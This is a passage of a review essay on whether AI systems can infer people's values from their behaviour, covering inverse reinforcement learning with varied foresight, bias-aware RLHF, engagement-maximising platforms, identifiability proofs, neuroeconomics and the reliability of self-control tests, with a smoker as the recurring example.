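Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people consider the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several planners that shared one reward function but looked ahead by different amounts, from 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for drivers. Each planner used a rough estimate for anything further off. Another part of the system, the *router*, learned how much weight to give each planner in each situation, and could, for instance, give more weight to a short-sighted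 planner when a car was close.

They tested the system on episodes it had not seen before.

| Method | Pedestrians' actions predicted | Drivers' actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Several planners, with fixed weights in each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several planners, with weights that depend on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions without inferring a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

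The new planner clearly improved prediction, but about two thirds of the gain for pedestrians and half the gain for drivers appeared even when the weights stayed fixed throughout an episode. Only the rest came from changes in foresight from moment to moment. Copying people's actions predicted them even better, so prediction alone would not be a reason to infer a reward.

Modelling foresight gave a better account of how people acted, but it hardly changed the inferred rewards, which are the model's estimate of what people wanted. The new method's rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. When the researchers trained the same method twice, the correlations between runs were about 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers. The two methods therefore differed little more than two runs of one method did. Kim and colleagues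 present this similarity as a sign that the shared reward is consistent.

That may be the right answer if both methods had already found roughly what people wanted. The inferred rewards didn't simply copy behaviour, since they favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten combinations of road position and traffic that the researchers examined, although participants more often stood still in six of them. This makes sense if people wait to cross safely. But the study didn't compare the inferred rewards with an independent measure of what each person wanted, so it can't show whether either method identified what people wanted.

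The researchers compared participants' foresight with their questionnaire answers. Drivers whose foresight changed more when a car was close tended to report more impulsive behaviour (a correlation of 0.42 after allowing for their scores in the game). The correlation for pedestrians was weaker and not statistically significant. The measure for drivers also varied a lot between training runs, so it isn't yet a reliable measure of impulsiveness.

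*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) offers a partial check of both prediction and values by studying chatbots instead of people. The researchers instructed language models to adopt 24 profiles, which differed in the weight they gave to the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these concerns conflicted.

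Allowing for limited planning and inconsistent choices improved predictions of new decisions. The inferred preferences also broadly matched the instructions given to the chatbots, though not for every concern, model or game. Preferences inferred from standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict what the same models did in the games. The instructions are only a rough check on the inferred preferences, since a chatbot may not fully adopt its profile, and humans have no such instructions to check their inferred values against.

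### When the raters are biased

After training a chatbot on vast amounts of text, developers refine it using people's ratings, and raters have failings too. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A chatbot trained on their answers would learn the same mistake.

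Horter and colleagues asked a second language model to judge how likely it was that a bias had influenced each rating, and set β for that rating by

β = σ( k × (θ − D) )

where D is the judged probability of bias, θ is the level at which the algorithm starts to distrust a rating, k sets how abruptly it does so, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a rating with a 90% probability of bias gets a β of 0.02, and one with a 20% probability gets 0.95. One trustworthy rating can then outweigh three doubtful ones.

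The test used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, with simulated ratings that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these ratings, a chatbot chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 lowered that to 1.7%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%.

The improvement depended on how often the judge recognised the bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The method also needs some unbiased ratings, because it can ignore a biased rating but can't reverse it.

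The experiment measured success by how well the output matched the answers in the dataset, so it did not test whether the method could predict real raters' answers or recover their personal values. This standard is reasonable for the Linda problem, which logic can settle. If the ratings were about cigarettes, the judge would have to decide whether wanting one was a bias. Horter and colleagues recognise this danger of paternalism, and defend the method by saying that they apply it only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational.

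The method also assumes that language models understand human failings. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with a large set of real human decisions. The models treated people as more rational than they were, both when predicting their choices and when simulating them. But when the models drew inferences about people from their choices, those inferences closely matched the ones other people drew. Liu and colleagues attribute this match to people also expecting one another to act rationally.

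A chatbot may therefore interpret a smoker's behaviour much as a stranger would, and mistake a lapse for a choice. Because strangers can make this mistake, Evans and colleagues' use of human judges also calls for caution, although those judges readily thought of temptation when the setting was familiar.

The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now old. Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin (2026) found that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often give rational answers to questions about beliefs. However, they studied the models' own choices, and a model that chooses like a person may still predict people's choices poorly.

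### Platforms that learn from impulsive use

Raters are at least trying to give a considered answer, but people scrolling through videos often aren't, and platforms learn from what they watch. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform, like the host, means well.

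In their model, a user sees one item after another. Each item is worth v to her on average, and staying for it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks her system 1, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. When no item hooks her, her system 2 decides whether to stay. On average,

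net value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

items seen = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each equation covers the part of the visit she wants, and the second covers the items she sits through after she has had enough. She foresees when a visit would have a negative net value and stays away.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform makes its content more and more moreish.

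| Moreishness (p) | Items seen | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that takes longer visits as a sign of satisfaction will keep raising the content's moreishness, p, until a visit is worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the starting values, as long as only moreishness changes and the content was worth visiting to begin with. If moreishness then rises slightly further, she suddenly quits, after longer visits had looked to the platform like steady improvement. The result assumes that she foresees what a visit will be like. A user who misjudged this could keep returning even though the visits left her worse off.

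Longer visits can also benefit the user. If the platform raised q to about 0.93 and left p at 0, she would again see 14 items, but the visit would be worth 7 to her instead of 1. Moreishness is not always bad either, since people may also value the content that hooks them. If v rose by 0.4 × p in the example above, the visit would be most valuable to her at a p of 0.5, with a net value of 6. The longest visit would come at a p of about 0.9 and would again be worth nothing.

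Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their model to real users, so they did not test how well it predicts behavior or recovers values. Like Peysakhovich, they assume that system 2's preferences are the user's true ones. But they prove that a platform can measure visits perfectly, act entirely in good faith, and still make its users worse off. The platform can't tell from a user's behavior during a 14-item visit whether the visit was worth 7 or 1 to her. Her decision whether to come back is more informative, because she makes it before the first item can hook her.

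## Can behaviour alone separate a person's values from their failings?

In simulations, algorithms inferred values best when researchers gave them some information about how the simulated agent planned. Nobody can tell an AI exactly how a particular smoker plans, so it would have to infer both her values and her failings from her behaviour. Watching her for longer helps only if the problem is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data could single out one answer.

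Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from their failings. To make the AI's task as easy as possible, they suppose it already knows the smoker's whole policy, including what she would do in situations she will never face. The AI can then predict her perfectly and has nothing left to learn by watching her.

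### Any values fit any behaviour

The AI has to split the smoker's policy into a reward function and a planner. The planner could be a rule that ignores the reward function and always produces her policy. With that planner, every possible reward function fits her behaviour, whether it rewards health, cigarettes or damage to her lungs.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs that fit any policy.

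| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid everything she does |

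An AI that accepted the first pair would have no reason to help her with anything. If it accepted the second, it would buy her more cigarettes. If it accepted the third, it would try to stop her from smoking, but also from eating breakfast and going to work.

Economists know of a construction similar to the greedy pair. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that anyone can fit a person's choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. If the smoker takes a cigarette 95 times out of 100, smoking gets a reward of −0.05 and going without gets −3.0. The Boltzmann formula with β at 1 turns these back into 95% and 5%. The fit is perfect because the rewards are just her choice probabilities rewritten as logarithms.

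Much less absurd pairs of a reward function and a way of reasoning can also disagree completely about what a person wants. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a poker hand that only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that she will win it. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites. An observer could tell which one she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

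This ignorance can do harm. Suppose a household robot must order either cigarettes or nicotine patches for a smoker, and knows that one is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but not which. The wrong order leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. If the robot tosses a coin, she is 1 worse off on average, and no other method has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which, whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

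### Why simplicity does not settle it

Many scientific theories can fit the same set of measurements, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. An AI could likewise look for the simplest planner and reward function that together produce the smoker's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

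A program can generate her behaviour by running any planner that fits it on the matching reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The indifferent pair needs only that shortest program and a few instructions, such as "ignore the rewards and do this". If the program takes a million bits and the instructions take a hundred, the indifferent pair takes 1,000,100 bits, and no other pair that fits can take much less than a million. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

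Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that any pair people would find reasonable is probably longer because, unlike the indifferent pair, it has to record which parts of her behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to class this influence as a bias, but class a willingness to pay more for better chocolate as a preference.

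This step is the weakest, and they present it as a conjecture. The shortest program for the smoker's behaviour may well contain her real values and the real flaws in her planning, since those produced the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would have to include that program and add something to it. The argument might also count against relying on simplicity in physics, since a "law" that listed every event in history would fit the evidence too, but few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason. However, if Hayden and Niv are right to doubt that the brain stores values, the shortest program might not divide into a planner and a reward function.

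A separate argument avoids this weak step. Whatever the correct planner and reward function are, we can make a second pair by reversing the sign of every reward and adding an instruction for the planner to reverse the signs back before it plans. The second pair produces the same behaviour and its description is hardly any longer, but an AI that served the new reward function would work against everything the smoker values.

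Even a few extra instructions could matter, though. In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability. If the reversal took ten bits, her real values would be 1,024 times as likely as their opposites. But the number of bits depends on the programming language. In a language built around minimising penalties instead of maximising rewards, the reversed pair might be shorter.

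Someone could design a language in which the program "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs an enormously long program, but they would need to know the correct pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign or finding the largest number take only short programs. They leave the cutoff for "short" to judgement. They also consider measures that count a program's running time, or that limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, but degenerate pairs remain among the simplest on each.

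### The unused gym membership

Knowing a person's planner would remove most of this ambiguity, but Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that some can remain if the person discounts hyperbolically. For such people, the assumption in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) that anyone who knows a person's planner and behaviour can deduce her preferences is too optimistic.

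In their example, a woman can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefits one step later. Buying costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefit is 30. She gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t), so at the start the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

Going home is worth 0, so the plan looks worthwhile. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth

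−16 + 30/2 = −1

and she would rather go home. What she does depends on how she deals with this inconsistency:

- A *resolute* agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naive* agent assumes it will keep to its plan, so it buys the membership, but then goes home.
- A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it goes home without paying.

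The naive and sophisticated agents are like the planners in Evans and colleagues' donut experiments. With exponential discounting, all three types would do the same thing.

Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann errors to each type. This gives an observer more information, because the frequency of each choice shows how much better one option seems to the woman than another, but it still isn't enough to identify her rewards. A method in their proof produces a second reward function for the gym by adding any amount to the reward for buying and subtracting twice that amount from both options that follow. The two changes cancel out because she gives rewards one step away half their weight. The table uses an amount of 20. The consistent discounter in its last row discounts exponentially, by 10% per step.

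| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home after buying | 0 | −40 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Value of the whole plan to her at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising minus going home, once she has bought | −1 | −1 |
| Value of the whole plan to a consistent discounter | 8.9 | −7.1 |

Under the first reward function, she would benefit from exercise but has trouble facing the unpleasant part. Under the second, she gets a thrill from signing up and then feels terrible whatever she does. She behaves the same way in both cases, but a consistent discounter should join and exercise under the first function and stay at home under the second.

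Skalse and Abate prove that for any reward function, there is another that produces identical behaviour in such a person but makes a different policy best for a consistent discounter. Even unlimited data on her behaviour may therefore not determine which policy is best for a consistent discounter with the same rewards.

The proof covers all three types of agent, with Boltzmann errors. It requires finitely many situations and actions, episodes that end within a fixed number of steps, and at least one choice that affects which situation comes next. The consistent discounter must also weight rewards one step away differently than the person does. Skalse and Abate don't try to establish which type is most like a real person.

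The proof also concerns a single, fixed environment, so observing the person in a second one might help. Suppose the gym made new members wait one step before their first visit, and the wait carried no penalty. At the start, the plan would be worth about 1.2 to the woman under the first reward function and 7.8 under the second, so she would sign up much more often if the second were correct. Rawat and Rust describe a related proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine her rewards up to a constant. Observing more environments doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their degenerate pairs fit what a person would do in every environment.

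When economists can't vary the environment, they often assume they know the reward for one action in each situation. Suppose a smoker faces ten situations with two options each. Her choices supply ten independent frequencies, but the economist has to estimate twenty rewards. Assuming that going without a cigarette is always worth 0 leaves only ten to estimate. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model will still fit her behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what she does when circumstances change, for example when the price of cigarettes doubles.

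### Testing people as well as watching them

An AI might learn more by changing what happens to someone and seeing how she responds. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied when this works. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options and learns how often each one succeeds. An AI sees her choices but not the results.

Suppose a restaurant gives a woman a good meal 80% of the time, but she recognises only three out of four good meals as good and never mistakes a bad meal for a good one. She will act exactly like an unbiased person whose meals there are good 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no analysis of choices alone can tell the two people apart. In their simulations, several statistical methods did no better than guessing, even with 800 choices from each user.

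They then let the AI make an option fail on purpose, which can expose *confirmation bias*. In their model, a user with this bias is more likely to see a failure as a success the more she trusts the option. After about 16 failures in a row, unbiased users had nearly always abandoned the option, while biased users kept choosing it. But forced failures can't expose the woman's bias about restaurants, because she already recognises every bad meal as bad and so responds to an extra one just as the unbiased person does.

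Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 consecutive failures would be intolerable in a real product, and think AI systems should never fabricate results. Their test also depends on knowing what kind of bias to look for. A user who stays with a failing option might be biased, or might like it for reasons unrelated to success.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further premise. In value modelling, that premise is a normative assumption, and people have proposed several.

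The most common assumption is that people mostly do what is best for them. This rules out the smoker having values opposite to those her actions suggest, because she would then be getting nearly everything wrong. Shah and colleagues relied on a version of this assumption when they started their algorithm with a perfect planner. But it doesn't rule out the greedy pair, in which the smoker never makes a mistake. An AI that tends not to attribute actions to error will conclude that she wants her cigarettes. Chan and colleagues found that assuming only random errors can be worse than making no inference.

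*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the person is still learning how to get what she wants, so her early mistakes count for less as evidence of her values. This seems sensible for someone trying out restaurants, but a woman who has smoked for twenty years has had plenty of time to learn, so her habit would look like a settled preference. A learner with strong enough confirmation bias also has some chance of choosing a worse option forever, as Biechy and colleagues prove.

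### Starting from a known goal

Another approach is to study how people plan in tasks where everyone agrees on the goal, as with Lee Sedol's losing moves at Go. In an example from Rawat and Rust, economists studied where professional tennis players chose to serve. The economists assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so they could infer from the players' choices what the players believed about their chances with each kind of serve. An AI could first learn how someone plans from tasks like these, as one version of Shah and colleagues' algorithm did, and then interpret choices whose goals it doesn't know.

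The assumption about the goal is often easy to accept, although a player might want to impress the crowd or save energy for the next match. The assumption that people plan the same way in other settings is harder to accept. A woman may think several moves ahead at chess and still light a cigarette without thinking. If the AI applies its model of her chess planning to her smoking, it will conclude that she has considered the consequences and wants to smoke. The method is therefore least reliable for impulses and strong emotions, which are hard to reproduce in a task with an agreed goal.

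### Believing what people regret

The smoker could tell the AI that she regrets her cigarettes. Saying so is also behaviour, so the impossibility result covers it too, even though most people would take it as good evidence. Armstrong (2020) explains in *Learning human preferences* that an algorithm can treat a statement as a "speech act", something a person does for its effect, as listeners often do with a dishonest politician's promises. The smoker might express regret only to please her doctor. To use her words as evidence of her values, the AI has to assume that she is sincere and that her regret deserves more weight than her smoking.

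Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If their preferences are the same in both cases, any difference between the two must come from bias. For example, people are often more patient in the choices they endorse than in the choices they make. Martin accepted that an AI would still need some examples of what counts as a bias, though perhaps fewer.

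This is probably the most useful of the proposals for the smoker, because she can say things that her smoking doesn't show. But approval has its own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions can change what people say about their values. The smoker may also regret smoking only because other people disapprove, in which case an AI that always sided with regret would help her quit something she wanted to keep doing.

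### Relying on judgements that people share

People often agree when they judge someone to be tired, tempted or confused. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, since the impossibility result applies to human observers too. An AI could try to learn these assumptions from people.

Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic version of how an AI might learn to tell biases from preferences. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of each, and the AI generalises from them well enough to make sense of psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, which then teach it much more about the difference. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences don't form natural groups. For example, the influence of an irrelevant number on what someone will pay is formally very similar to a taste, and has little in common with hindsight bias. The AI would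 then sort the labelled examples correctly but make serious mistakes elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues found that chatbots interpret people's choices much as other people do, which supports the optimistic version. But those interpretations may be wrong, and people don't all share the same standards. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

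An AI that relies on shared judgements must therefore assume that the people it learned from are right about this smoker. If those people disagree, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. Armstrong argues that greater intelligence would not remove that need, just as even an ideal learner would misclassify pictures if people had given it the wrong labels.

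## Can brain data and laboratory tests supply the missing assumptions?

A smoker's everyday behaviour can't show which cigarettes are mistakes, but the process that led to each one might. Some economists have hoped that brain science would identify mistaken choices, and psychologists have built dozens of tests of impulsiveness. An AI could use the brain science to decide which choices to give less weight, and the tests to decide how much less weight to give them for a particular smoker.

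### Cue-triggered mistakes

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) built a model of addiction on three premises: addicts often take drugs by mistake, past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and they know this and try to manage it. In the model, a person in a "cold" mode weighs all the consequences before acting. A cue, such as the smell of smoke, may put her into a "hot" mode, in which she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's system for forecasting rewards, so that a cue makes the drug seem better than it will be.

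In the model, drug use is sometimes rational and sometimes a cue-triggered error, as the same two economists explain in a plainer summary, *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005). A smoker in the cold mode may light a cigarette because she wants one. Whether a cigarette counts as a mistake depends on the process that led to it, not on how much harm it does.

On this account, an AI could learn about a smoker's values from how she manages her exposure to cues. Suppose an evening with friends who smoke is worth 3 units to her but has a 30% chance of triggering a cigarette, while an evening at home is worth 1 unit and has a 5% chance. If she stays at home, she gives up 2 units to reduce the risk by 25 percentage points, so she must count a triggered cigarette as a loss of more than 8 units. An AI that knew the other numbers could infer this even if she smoked every time a cue triggered the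 urge.

The inference relies on the normative assumption that her cold choices express her values and her hot ones don't. Bernheim and Rangel use neuroscience to argue that the hot mode exists, but whether choices made in that mode should count as expressing her values is a separate question.

### The case against looking inside

The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2008) objected to this whole approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argue that economics is about choices, so the content of an economic theory is what it predicts people will choose. In their view, a theory inspired by brain scans adds something only if it predicts new choices, and economists can test those predictions against observed choices without the scans.

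They also object to judging people's welfare by a "true utility" that differs from the utility governing their choices. They call this "a form of social activism" in which economists recommend that a person change her preferences, or that someone in authority intervene on her behalf.

The economist Noah Smith answered both arguments on his blog in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015). Share prices depend on how much investors dislike risk and on what they expect to happen. Price data alone can't show which has changed, but a survey of investors' expectations might. An AI has the same difficulty separating a reward function from a planner, so it would be unwise to rule out a whole category of evidence in advance.

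Smith replied that any standard of welfare is a value judgement, including one based on choices. This seems right, because an AI that took every cigarette as proof of what the smoker wants would also be making a normative assumption. That assumption is close to the "greedy" interpretation, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed would fit any behaviour. But Smith conceded that mapping brain science onto economic models had proved very hard, and that he couldn't think of many successes.

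Bernheim shares many of the critics' doubts. In *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (2008), he imagines a malevolent authority that exploits everyone while giving them the brain activity of a lifetime of pleasant experiences. Hardly anyone would call that a good life, so welfare must include more than brain activity. He also imagines someone who always chooses A over B, however and whenever she faces the choice, while a brain measure favors B. He would conclude that the measure had missed something she cared about. He thinks neuroscience could be more useful when a person's choices conflict, as the smoker's do.

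### Which model, and which standard?

A student article in the *UCL Journal of Economics*, Zhu's *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2026), separates two tasks that this dispute tends to run together. One is finding out how a person makes decisions, and the other is choosing a standard for what makes her better off. Zhu writes the value that drives a person's choices as

value = λ × long-run value + (1 − λ) × short-run value

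where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on her long-run interests, which a cue may lower. Suppose a cigarette has a long-run value of −2 and a short-run value of 3. With λ at 0.8, smoking is worth −1 and she refuses. If the sight of a packet lowers λ to 0.3, smoking is worth 1.5 and she accepts.

A rival theory, *rational addiction*, holds that she has weighed the costs and smokes because it is worth it to her overall. Zhu points out that both theories can predict the same smoking, the same response to an expected price rise and the same stated wish to stop, yet imply different prediction errors in the brain. Zhu proves that brain data can separate two such theories if and only if they imply different brain signals for the same choices. The proof assumes that researchers have already decided which kinds of relation between brain signals and prediction errors to allow.

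No brain data can settle whether to judge the smoker's welfare by the long-run standard or the short-run one. If a shop hides its cigarettes and she goes without as a result, she is 2 units better off by the long-run standard and 3 units worse off by the short-run one. Even a perfect measurement of λ would not change either figure.

Zhu applies this to Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales according to the buyer's date of birth. The government's assessment valued each year of healthy life at £70,000 and discounted future health by 1.5% a year. Those are value judgements that no scan of a smoker could have supplied, and the assessment used no brain measurements. Scans might have helped show whether teenagers start smoking by choice or because of cues, but the existing studies mostly record smokers looking at pictures of cigarettes, not deciding whether to buy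 them. Zhu concludes that brain data could in principle distinguish between the theories but can't do so yet.

### What a brain signal means

Even the more modest task requires *reverse inference*, the neuroscientists' term for working backwards from brain activity to the mental process behind it. This is difficult because most brain regions take part in many processes. Suppose the ventral striatum is active in 80% of cue-triggered choices and 40% of considered ones. If half of a smoker's cigarettes are cue-triggered, activity there raises the probability that a particular cigarette was cue-triggered from 50% to 67%. If only a tenth are, the probability rises from 10% to 18%. The AI therefore needs to know how common lapses are before it can use the scan to detect one.

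Bernheim raises a deeper problem with how researchers identify the brain regions that register pleasure. They observe that people choose things that activate a region, or report pleasure while it is active. If the identification rests on choices, it is hard to see how the region's activity could overrule choices. If it rests on reports, the activity can't show when reports are wrong. He adds that the same circuits may do other jobs, that a measure may miss whatever is hard to detect, and that someone would still have to decide how to combine signals from different regions and moments.

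Reverse inference can still supply weak evidence. In one of Bernheim's examples, a player's moves in a game fit two explanations. Either she assumes her opponent moves at random, or she thinks one step further and assumes her opponent expects her to move at random. Earlier studies linked activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to the deeper reasoning. If a scan shows a lot of activity there, it makes sense to lean towards the second explanation when predicting how she will play her next game, though the scan doesn't prove it.

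Few people will ever have their brains scanned while making everyday choices, such as buying cigarettes. For value modelling, the realistic use of brain data is therefore to improve a general model of how people decide, which an AI would then apply to people whose brains have not been measured.

### Inferring the brain's objectives

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, consider the more ambitious idea of working out the reward function that the brain uses to learn. Like Juechems and Summerfield, they stress that the brain generates its own rewards, and they add that it does so for many drives at once, including food, sleep, affection and social recognition. Many rewards shrink as a person gets more of them, so water stops being rewarding once she is no longer thirsty. The reward function also changes over a lifetime.

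They describe three ways to find it. Researchers could trace the circuits that carry reward signals, starting with flies and mice. They could combine inverse reinforcement learning with brain recordings, so that the recordings rule out some of the reward functions that behaviour allows. Or they could calculate rewards from prediction errors. In the standard learning rule,

prediction error = reward + γ × value of the next situation − value of the current one

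where γ discounts the future. Anyone who knew the other terms could solve for the reward. If the error is 0.5, the current situation is worth 2, the next is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the reward must have been 0.5 + 2 − 0.9 = 1.6.

The calculation requires both values, and an error of 1 in the first makes the calculated reward wrong by 1 too. If Hayden and Niv are right that the brain doesn't normally store values, there may be no values to use. Daw and colleagues also found that activity in the ventral striatum mixed two kinds of value, so the signal is messier than the rule implies.

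Songbirds are the most encouraging case. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and while it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. Researchers can thus observe a standard learned from another bird acting as a reward. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may acquire cultural or aesthetic values in a similar way.

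Other evidence in the report is discouraging. Researchers have tried to infer the brain's objectives by training artificial networks on various tasks and checking which network best matches brain activity. But a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate between German and English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well, so a close match doesn't reveal the brain's objective. For networks that process images, scores on this kind of test had barely improved in six years.

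Two years later, Kim and colleagues still inferred pedestrians' and drivers' rewards from behaviour alone, but suggested that brain recordings could later be used to check how far ahead people were looking. Zhu warns that a system that maximised activity in a user's striatum might push her towards quick rewards that leave her worse off. The brain's reward function would presumably give nicotine a high score, even in a smoker who wants to quit.

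### Tests of self-control

Behavioural tests are cheaper than scans, and an AI could give them to anyone with a phone. A test is useful for one person only if it gives her roughly the same score next month. Researchers measure this with *retest reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. It runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise).

In *Large-Scale Analysis of Test–Retest Reliabilities of Self-Regulation Measures* (2019), Enkavi and colleagues retested 150 people on a large set of self-control measures some months after the first test. The median reliability was about 0.67 for questionnaires and only 0.31 for behavioural tasks. Brain scans taken during tasks also had low reliability, with measured activity averaging about 0.40 across 90 experiments with about a thousand people.

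A task can have low reliability even though the effect it measures is real. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they slow down when the word names a different colour. If this slows people by 60 milliseconds on average, their true scores have a standard deviation of 10, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 15, then nearly everyone will show the effect, but its reliability is 10² / (10² + 15²) = 0.31. Experimenters like tasks that affect everyone in much the same way, which makes those tasks poor measures of how people differ.

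Discounting tasks are an exception. Ahn and colleagues reported in 2020 that an algorithm that chose each question based on earlier answers could estimate a person's discount rate with a reliability of 0.95 or more, using 10 to 20 questions. But even a precise discount rate doesn't explain why someone discounts.

### Is impulsivity one trait?

Tasks and questionnaires mostly disagree about who is more impulsive, though they should largely agree if impulsivity were a single trait. In five studies with more than 2,600 people, scores on a leading self-control questionnaire had no relationship with performance on the Stroop task or a similar test of ignoring distractions. Low reliability weakens any correlation, so some of the disagreement may be noise. But the two also measure different things, since a questionnaire covers how someone usually behaves over months of ordinary life, while a task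 records how she responds to an instruction over a few minutes.

The psychologists Justin Strickland and Matthew Johnson argued in 2021 that their field should stop treating impulsivity as one construct, because its supposed components correlate weakly and predict different things. A widely used questionnaire already scores several tendencies separately, including acting rashly when upset, failing to plan, giving up on tasks and seeking thrills. These tendencies call for different corrections. If someone acts rashly when upset, an AI might distrust only the purchases they make after a quarrel, but this would not help with someone who never plans.

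The best evidence for a broad trait comes from ratings of people's conduct. One study followed about a thousand children in Dunedin, New Zealand. Children whom parents, teachers and others rated lower on self-control tended to have worse health, less money and more criminal convictions at age 32. A combined score can predict outcomes like these even if it mixes several causes. A health service can therefore use it, but it doesn't show which of someone's choices an AI should discount.

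More realistic tasks may close some of the gap. An earlier team found that performance in the driving game Kim and colleagues analysed matched people's reports of their own impulsivity better than standard laboratory measures did. Kim and colleagues' own measure, the change in foresight near other cars, is much less settled. Near cars, drivers tended to look further ahead, while pedestrians looked less far ahead. Kim and colleagues state that their measures are not suitable for diagnosing or screening anyone.

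### Measuring the effect of mood

The models of mood described earlier face the same test. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026), Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues studied 163 healthy volunteers, who did one or more mood-changing tasks twice, two weeks apart. The tasks were a lottery, a quiz and a set of puzzles in which any answer could seem right, so that the researchers could decide in advance when to say "correct". After each result, people rated their mood. The model that best fitted the ratings resembles Rutledge and colleagues' happiness equation, but it leaves out expected values and lets the previous mood colour each new result:

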